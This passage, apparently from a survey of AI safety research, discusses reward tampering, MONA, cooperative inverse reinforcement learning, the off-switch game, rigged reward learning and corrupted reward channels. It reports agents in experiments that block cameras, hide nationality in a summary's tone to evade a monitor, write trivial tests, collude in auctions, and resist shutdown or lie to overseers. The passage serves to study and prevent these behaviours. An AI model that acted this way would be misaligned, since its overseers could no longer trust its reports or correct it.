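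To score imagined futures, the agent must be able to find out what its reward function would give in states it has not reached. Everitt and colleagues call this query access, and expect it to be fairly easy to add to most agents that plan with a model of the world, though perhaps harder for others. When the reward function is stored as a program, the agent can run it on imagined states. But a human overseer who judges only finished work can't score those states, so the designers must first train a model to predict the overseer's verdicts, and that model may make errors.

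### Rewards computed from beliefs

Current-RF optimisation does not stop an agent from deceiving its reward function. A picture in front of the camera would fool today's function as well as tomorrow's, so a plan to put one there scores highly. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a second grid, where the agent sees only four nearby squares and gets reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on one tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

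The proposed remedy is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just taped pictures of diamonds to its lens has the information to work out that the diamonds are fake, and a reward computed from its beliefs can depend on that information. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions*, a response to the delusion-box argument. As motivation, he says that he cares whether his dogs are happy and, while they are out of sight, judges this from his mental model of them, so he has a reason to keep that model accurate.

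In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent guesses the setting one step ahead, and its utility is 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites what it sees, every guess has an even chance and the average falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching. An agent rewarded for matching its observation could instead write the matching observation itself and score 1 every time.

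The argument works because the agent needs fresh observations to keep its beliefs accurate. Hibbard notes an exception when the world is deterministic and the agent has fully learned it. The agent then learns nothing from further observations, so utility based on its model gives it no reason to keep them accurate. He presents the approach through examples, without a general proof. The approach also requires designers to specify what they care about before they know how the agent's model will represent it. The agent has to find something in its learned model that fits a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", and it may fail.

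Everitt and Hutter add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent's model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function built for the old encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans around such changes may therefore have an incentive to protect its model from retraining, while one that ignores them does not. Observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, since beliefs can't contain information that the agent never received.

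*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper by Everitt and Hutter, is more critical. It argues that defining utility on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions defined on states directly assign high utility to it. Hibbard told them that he considers his own functions different in spirit from those they analyse. The disagreement leaves the designer with much of the original problem, which is to write a function that assigns high utility to the right things.

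For the coding agent that reports that all tests pass, a belief-based reward would depend on whether the agent itself believes they pass. The agent would then gain nothing by lying, because a lie changes only the overseer's belief. But someone would have to read the agent's belief reliably, and the agent could exploit any mistake in the reading. Everitt and Hutter consider a reliable reading possible in principle, because the relation between an agent's beliefs and the world stays stable when the agent has no incentive to alter its model.

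Another option is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. On the second grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right and then stops. A designer who could write that function would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

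### Checking each experience before learning from it

Most agents learn their reward estimates from experience, which is a problem for current-RF optimisation. An agent that discovers a way to tamper by accident will record a high reward and learn from it, so its current reward estimate will soon favour tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) addresses this by checking each surprising experience before the agent learns from it.

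Their method copies the agent and trains one copy with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both policies using the agent's current estimates, held fixed. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. To save computation, the method runs this check only when the reward differs enough from what the agent predicted.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond brings +1 per step and each rock −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10. The agent first trains on a grid without the switch. When it later finds the switch and receives +10, the copy that learns from this experience starts pushing rocks. Rocks are still bad under the agent's current estimates, so that copy scores lower and the agent rejects the experience. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agent did about as well as one trained directly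 on the intended reward. The same held in three other grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws.

The look-ahead was essential. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single training update did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour. Freezing the reward estimates after the initial training worked in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the estimates contained errors.

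Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of any relevant policy's intended return is off by at most ε, the check rejects every experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. For example, if the estimates are off by up to 5 points, the check can accept an experience that lowers the intended return by up to 10. The method does not guarantee that ε is small.

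The initial data must contain no hacking. In one grid task, 300 steps of initial training were enough for every run to avoid hacking, but without initial training the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. Clean data may not be enough in general, because Cohen's world hypothesis and signal hypothesis both fit data from a period without tampering. The result therefore depends on how the agent's estimates extend to situations it has not seen. In these small environments, they extended the way the designers wanted. The method also cannot help if the agent's estimates already assign high value to the wrong thing, as they would in a boat race where the designers reward collecting boosts.

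A tomato-watering task supports the point about beliefs. When the agent steps into a bucket, every square looks like a watered tomato. The check worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues scored the policies with a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, but the extra computation is manageable at this scale. No one has yet shown that the method works for large language models.

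### Shortening the planning horizon

Another way to change the objective is to make the agent myopic, though developers may still want it to carry out long plans. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two by having an overseer supply the foresight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it only on

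r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only by taking steps that each look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues show the effect with a causal influence diagram. With ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. With MONA, it has a control incentive over only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards don't count towards the objective for the current action.

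In the first MONA experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness without checking how much of the problem they cover, and this score counts a tenth as much as the code's score. Suppose careful and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the code then earns 0.6 against the careful tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total score for the test-writing step, which is 0.7 with careful tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the tests' own score for that step, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

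After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less observed reward than ordinary training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

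In the second experiment, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent given ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost none. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

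The third experiment is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. If the honest route takes 5 steps and the dishonest one takes 15, they earn 0.95 and 1.85. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. When MONA training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, the network learned to push in a single box instead.

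Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval that depends on real outcomes restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove. Even approval set by an accurate prediction market could do this, because traders might foresee that a hidden signal will earn reward and bid up the approval without mentioning the signal.

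### What a short horizon costs and leaves open

An agent that learns only plans its overseer can follow will miss some good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In theory, MONA loses nothing if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, because it then finds an optimal policy. If the approval instead reflects how an expert would continue, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Real approval will usually be less accurate. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

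Designers can also choose a horizon longer than one step but shorter than the whole task. On the camera grid, a longer horizon made agents better at the task when the approval was noisy, but also more likely to block the camera. The right length depends on how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes, which designers generally won't know.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Lying to an overseer can also be rewarded within one step. In the earlier two-period example, a myopic agent would make the false report in the first period because it would give the second period no weight. MONA removes the agent's reason to wait for a chance to seize control, and therefore its reason to be honest while waiting. The overseer still has to be able to recognise a lie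 within a single step.

A short horizon doesn't strictly rule out longer schemes either. An agent may take the first step of one because that step pays immediately, and then exploit the position this puts it in. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so behaviour need not change smoothly with the horizon. They think agents are unlikely to stumble into elaborate schemes, which is plausible, but this is a judgement about real environments and does not follow from their theorem.

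### From the objective to the trained agent

The results about incentives apply to an agent that maximises the stated objective. The planning agents in Everitt and Hutter's appendix do this by construction, because the program lists the possible policies, scores each one with the current reward function and picks the best. A large neural network trained on rewards has no such explicit step. Training adjusts it until its behaviour scores well, and many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour.

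Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a good training objective, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to adopt it. Everitt and Hutter state that their work concerns only outer alignment. A network trained with a current-RF objective could still learn to pursue a different goal, and tampering might serve that goal. The missing path in the diagram would then offer no protection, because the diagram's utility node would not represent what the network was pursuing.

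Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, and that a model might still exploit its reward because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. They also cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020 because a model trained one step at a time could still learn to plan ahead internally. This objection is hard to answer with diagrams because it concerns what the network computes rather than what its training rewards.

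Training can also fail to produce behaviour that the objective favours. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training gave them a reason to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude, including hiding information about their limits in the size of their opening bids, which raised their rewards. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the agents trained with MONA did. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning setup.

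## Agents that learn their goal from the overseer

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but also no reason to check whether it is right. Another group of researchers proposes giving the agent the goal of doing what the overseer wants, while leaving it uncertain what that is. The overseer's instructions, choices and corrections then become evidence about the goal, and an agent that falsifies them makes its own evidence less reliable. If this works, the agent does better by learning honestly than by lying, even without a monitor or a penalty.

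### A reward that only the human knows

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that sees people make coffee every morning can infer that they value coffee. But the robot should not want coffee for itself, and watching someone make it efficiently is a poor way to learn the job. A person who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

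*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems by treating the situation as a game between a human and a robot. They act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching the human act. Later papers often call this kind of game an assistance game.

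In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work would then conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the same robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

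Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ, but finding such a pair is still a hard planning problem.

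### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action with utility U for the human, but does not know U. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

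*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and considers every utility for her from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice accepts if she likes the hotel, which has a 60% chance and gives her an average utility of 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

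The gain of 8 equals the expected loss that Alice's refusal prevents, which is 0.4 × 20. In general, when the human always chooses correctly, the gain from asking over the best alternative is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could help but could also harm. A robot that is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel, with utilities from −10 to 90, still has a slightly higher expected utility if it asks (40.5) than if it books without asking (40).

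Lying to Alice would destroy this gain. If Rob described the hotel so misleadingly that she always approved, he would learn nothing from her approval, and asking would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking. But Rob loses by lying only because his payoff is Alice's utility. If he were trained on her approval, with a reward of 1 for each yes, he would earn 1 with the misleading description and an average of 0.6 with the honest one. Uncertainty about the goal removes the incentive to lie only if the agent treats feedback as evidence about its reward and not as the reward itself.

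Suppose Alice mistakenly gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she likes the hotel. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε in the first example and 40.5 − 41ε in the second.

| Rob's beliefs about Alice's utility | Book without asking | Ask, no errors | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A confident robot therefore ignores even a very reliable human, which is sometimes what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

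The analogy between asking and gathering free information has limits, too. Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real agents may lack that certainty, since exact updating is often computationally infeasible, and that designers may prefer agents that give extra weight to the worst case. Either kind of agent can rationally refuse free information.

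*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post on the off-switch game, considers games that last more than one round. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and a corrigible agent is one that cooperates with correction.) Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other may be good, so it ignores the shutdown order, sitting out only that round and proposing the other action in the next. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a rational human then orders a shutdown only if no action is worth taking.

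Each question also takes up the human's time. In the second hotel example, Rob gains 0.5 by asking, so it books without asking if the penalty for taking up that time is above 0.5. The post suggests this may be acceptable, since nobody wants a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. An agent that asks only when it is really uncertain, and still stops when told to, may be safe enough if its uncertainty is well calibrated.

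### Rigging the answer

Neth's examples assume that asking does not change what Alice wants. If Rob could change her preferences through its proposals, Rob might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The child who asks a parent for career advice could likewise change what the parent wants.

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule ρ that gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each candidate reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is tempting to have the agent maximise

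V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

where π is its policy. This scores each history with the reward functions that the history leads the agent to adopt. If the agent's actions affect which reward function it adopts, it can raise V by steering towards one that is easy to satisfy.

The child knows that the mother would answer "banker" (worth 10) and the father would answer "doctor" (worth 1). In a modified version of the example, asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right.

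| | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Value the child maximises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under both of the reward functions it might have. It does so because it compares one option's score under the banker reward function with the other option's score under the doctor reward function.

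For a process to be unriggable, its expected reward function

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

must be the same for every policy π, and must stay independent of the agent's further choices from any point in the history. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every candidate reward function. Roughly, if another policy did better under each candidate, it would also do better under their average. The agent cannot change that average, so the other policy would have had the higher value. Conversely, any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if the candidate reward functions are suitably relabelled.

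Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" still walks to the mother before collecting the money, and earns 9.5. It could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money, but under its learning process, only a parent's answer can determine its goal.

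If the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", it asks neither. Until it asks, it gives the two careers equal weight, so taking the money is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would be worth only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent therefore takes the money and, by not asking, avoids the doctor's reward function that both parents would have given it. Under that function, taking the money scores −0.1.

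### Why a rigged question is a kind of lie

Nobody in the family says anything false, but anyone who hears that the child became a banker on a parent's advice will wrongly think that the parents chose the goal. The falsehood is easier to see when the agent changes the answer itself. One example is the algorithm that gives away the password it asks for, which in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* is a bot guarding the private part of a forum. A correct password is supposed to be evidence that the user has a right to enter. If the bot has told the user the password, it is no longer evidence of this, so the bot has caused its overseer to make a false report, even though the user typed the password and the bot read it correctly.

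A process that learns fixed facts does not offer this opportunity. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to possible worlds μ, and the agent's actions only help it work out which world it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) P(μ | h).

The second factor on the right is ordinary learning about the world. If an agent gives a fact a probability of 50%, it can't expect the answer to any question to change that probability on average. If a yes would raise it, a no must lower it by enough to keep the average at 50%. The agent can choose how much to find out, but it can't choose what is true. The child whose parents always agree is in this position.

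Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has a fixed fact to discover. If someone will instead fill the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the contents itself. The agent could also be told to maximise whatever someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the message would have been.

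The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy. On the grid, Armstrong and colleagues chose walking to the mother as the default. An agent that already knew her answer went straight to the money when she would say "banker" and to the stethoscope when she would say "doctor".

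An uninfluenceable learning process can still have a bad target. The rule "find out what the mother wants and do the opposite" is as uninfluenceable as "find out what the mother wants and do it". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and give up some ability to make corrections later.

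### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its colour and a reward if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps its reward function for its opponent's. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

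The family example shows the same gap if the four combinations of parental answers are equally likely. The process is unriggable because "banker" and "doctor" each have an even chance whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the goal. On the grid, an agent with this learning process asked the father because he was nearer. If the mother's answer is correct, that agent earned 2.45 on average, while an agent that asked her earned 5.

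Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history. Observations have the same probabilities under both processes, so the two have the same optimal policies.

The proof builds a fixed reward function for each possible world, where a world is a complete list of what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions, including sequences it never tries. The construction starts with the reward function the agent expects before it acts, then adds, for every possible sequence of actions, the change that this world's observations would make to that expectation. The agent sees only the observations along the path it takes. Because the process is unriggable, the changes on the other paths average to zero, leaving the same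 expectation as the original process.

For the family with four equally likely combinations, the starting point is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's. Each answer of "banker" adds half the banker's function and subtracts half the doctor's, and each answer of "doctor" does the reverse.

| Mother, father | Fixed reward function | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banker, banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
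| Banker, doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor, banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor, doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the first two worlds remain, and their average reward is (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10, as in the original process. If she says "doctor", the other two remain, and their average reward is 1.

Despite the theorem, designers still have to check that the fixed fact the agent learns is the one they care about. In the parents example, one of the goals subtracts half a doctor's reward, which neither parent proposed. And since optimal policies stay the same, the chess agent that swaps sides and loses on purpose is also optimal for some uninfluenceable process.

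The causal influence diagrams of Everitt and Hutter express much of the same theory differently. They divide the agent's observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which inform the agent about the reward function, and they include a separate node for the user's true reward function. Armstrong and colleagues keep all observations in a single history and use ρ to turn that history into probabilities for reward functions. They liken riggability to an incentive to tamper with feedback. For uninfluenceable processes, the two kinds of graph look almost the same. The pair (μ, η) corresponds to the environment and the user's reward function in the causal version, although the individual parts do not match because μ also contains facts about the user. The causal version makes it easier to see which path an agent could use to tamper, while the version using ρ gives an exact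 test of whether the agent can shift its expected goal.

### The assumed link between feedback and reward

To learn from feedback, an agent needs to know how likely each piece of feedback would be under each possible goal. In Bayes' rule,

P(R | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | R) × P(R),

the term P(feedback | R) is this link, and feedback alone can't establish it. Suppose Alice approves eight hotels and rejects two. One hypothesis is that she likes the eight and says what she thinks. Another is that she likes the two and always says the opposite. Both fit her answers perfectly. Asking whether she means what she says only produces another answer that needs interpreting.

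Designers therefore have to build in an assumption, such as that people usually choose what is best for them. This assumption also protects the agent from Cohen's argument about the display and the camera. An agent that assumes its reward is the human's θ, and that signals are only evidence about θ, has no reason to hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera. No experiment could lead it to conclude that the signal is the reward. However, it also couldn't use experiments to correct a mistake the designers made about how signals relate to θ.

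In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) object to the standard assumption that feedback is secure, arguing that in realistic settings the agent can influence every feedback mechanism. They imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games. The user becomes more predictable and easier to please, and ratings go up. An agent with the right model of the user would discount those ratings because it would know it had caused them. An agent that assumes ratings always reflect what the user wants would take them as proof that it had done well.

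### When the uncertainty runs out

An agent defers to a human because the human knows something it doesn't, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. In the off-switch game, the robot's gain from deferring shrinks to zero as it becomes certain of what the human wants.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is correct and has begun to pursue the first. It sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, concludes that the first goal is wrong, and considers the other two equally likely. Say that a compromise between those two would score 0.5 whichever is correct, and that shutting down would score 0.7 because the humans know the correct goal and would pursue it themselves. The AI prefers shutting down to compromising. But it could also avoid shutdown, learn the correct goal by studying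 the humans, and then pursue it more capably than they can, scoring perhaps 0.95. An AI that expects to be able to learn the correct goal this way therefore has a reason to resist shutdown.

Making human behaviour uninformative would preserve the AI's uncertainty about its goal, but the AI would then have no reason to defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an AI less confident than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait for the human but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

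One reply is that the AI stops deferring here only once deference is no longer needed. If one of the three goals is the humans' goal, an AI that has identified it will do what they want. The objection is serious if all three are wrong. The AI will then become confident in whichever wrong goal fits the evidence best, and will respond to later protests as if programmers had given it that goal from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is certain about the paperclips and would welcome advice only about the colour, which it is unsure of.

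The argument about running out of uncertainty depends largely on whether the agent can learn the right goal, given the range of goals its designers started with and the link they assumed between those goals and feedback. If it can, little harm is done when it stops deferring at the end of learning. Otherwise, the agent defers only while it is still learning, and may stop sooner if it foresees what it will learn.

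### Agents with a mistaken model

A mistaken model can make an agent stop deferring to its overseer even while the agent remains uncertain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

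The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. It is still unsure about θ and can still learn it from the human, but θ no longer affects its decision. In 5% of cases the error occurs and θ = 1, which results in a loss of 50. Even if the human always conveys θ correctly, the expected total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. An order to shut down before the damage occurs does not help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

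The theorems about deference still hold, but they assume that the robot has the right beliefs about θ and knows how θ determines reward. Carey argues that an off switch exists for the cases where such assumptions fail. One proposed safeguard has the robot obey for a while and then check whether its model predicts what the human does, but Carey shows that this can also fail. If the robot's software records two different actions as the same one, its predictions look perfect, and it then repeats the worse action.

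A robot's model of the human can be wrong even when the human behaves perfectly rationally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. The robot assumes that the person acts like an expert who ignores it. With a partial tower in place, the next block can go on top or at the side. Both moves suit an L shape, but only the side move suits the other shape. The robot therefore gives a side move probability 1 if the person wants the other shape and 1/2 if they want the L. If its initial belief in the other shape is b, a side move raises it to 2b / (1 + b). For b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot still completes the L. When b is below a third, no move by the person will stop the robot from completing the L.

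Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the move as teaching. A person who wanted the L and considered how the robot would react would put the block on top, because the robot cannot misread that move. The robot can therefore infer from a side move that the person wants the other shape. In a class of games where each goal has its own distinguishing move, this reading identifies the goal in one step and yields an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game. The approach replaces one assumption about people with another, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the resulting robot responds more readily to people's actions even if the new assumption is inaccurate.

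Carey instead recommends a shutdown mechanism that depends on as few assumptions as possible. In his example, hard-coding the robot's response to the shutdown order restores a positive expected value of 0.9. The human recommends the safe action to a working robot, which takes it for a reward of 1, and switches off a faulty robot for a reward of 0. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the switch works, it does so, and the expected value becomes negative again. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on helps only if it would lose something by avoiding the switch. The robot will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so, for instance by reusing the switch's parts. Carey therefore wants a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify, together with an agent that has some incentive to keep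 the module working even when its beliefs about reward are wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

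## Overseers with corrupted or partial information

An agent that treats feedback as evidence about its goal can learn only what the feedback shows. Some researchers therefore ask whether any learner could use the feedback to tell good work from work that only looks good. If none could, honest learning is impossible, however well the designers choose the objective. Feedback can be inadequate because something alters it before it reaches the agent, or because an honest overseer sees only part of what happened.

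### A reward signal that can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study altered feedback. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning, and add a corruption function C. This function turns the intended reward Ṙ(s) of a state s, which they call the true reward, into the observed reward

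R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent sees R̂ but knows neither the intended reward Ṙ nor the function C. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. C turns every intended reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing where the sensor works. C can also represent a software bug, an overseer's misjudgement or deliberate tampering.

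Random noise is an easier problem, because an agent can average it out by returning to the same state. Averaging doesn't correct the error in the shower, because the observed reward there is 1 on every visit.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it gets than an agent that knows the truth. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem: if every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. A three-room version of the shower example shows why.

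| Room | Observed reward | Intended reward if the sensor is right | Intended reward if the sensor inverts everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot sees the same numbers whether the sensor is right or inverted. If it stays in the shower, it gets 1 per step in the first case and 0 in the second, so its worst-case regret is 1 per step. If it stays in the hall, it gets 0.5 in both. Whatever it does, its average rewards in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them it gets 0.5 or less where the best policy gets 1. More experience would not help, because it would be the same in both cases. The general proof pairs every possible environment with a mirror image in the same way.

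A sensor that inverts everything is an extreme case, and designers usually know more than the theorem assumes. But a second theorem shows that modest knowledge may not be enough to prevent high regret. Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, many states have a high intended reward, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues construct cases like this in which an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.9 when n is ten.

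For almost any starting beliefs, the same is true of an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about intended reward. After exploring, it settles on the state whose observed reward it considers the best sign of high intended reward, and that state may be corrupt.

### Feedback on a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that fails there. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. Stories about good and bad conduct could provide similar feedback, as could careful evaluations in the laboratory.

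Formally, an agent in state s sees a pair (s′, R̂ₛ(s′)), which is a report on the reward of state s′ that it receives while in s. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the intended reward of s′ when it can receive reports on s′ either

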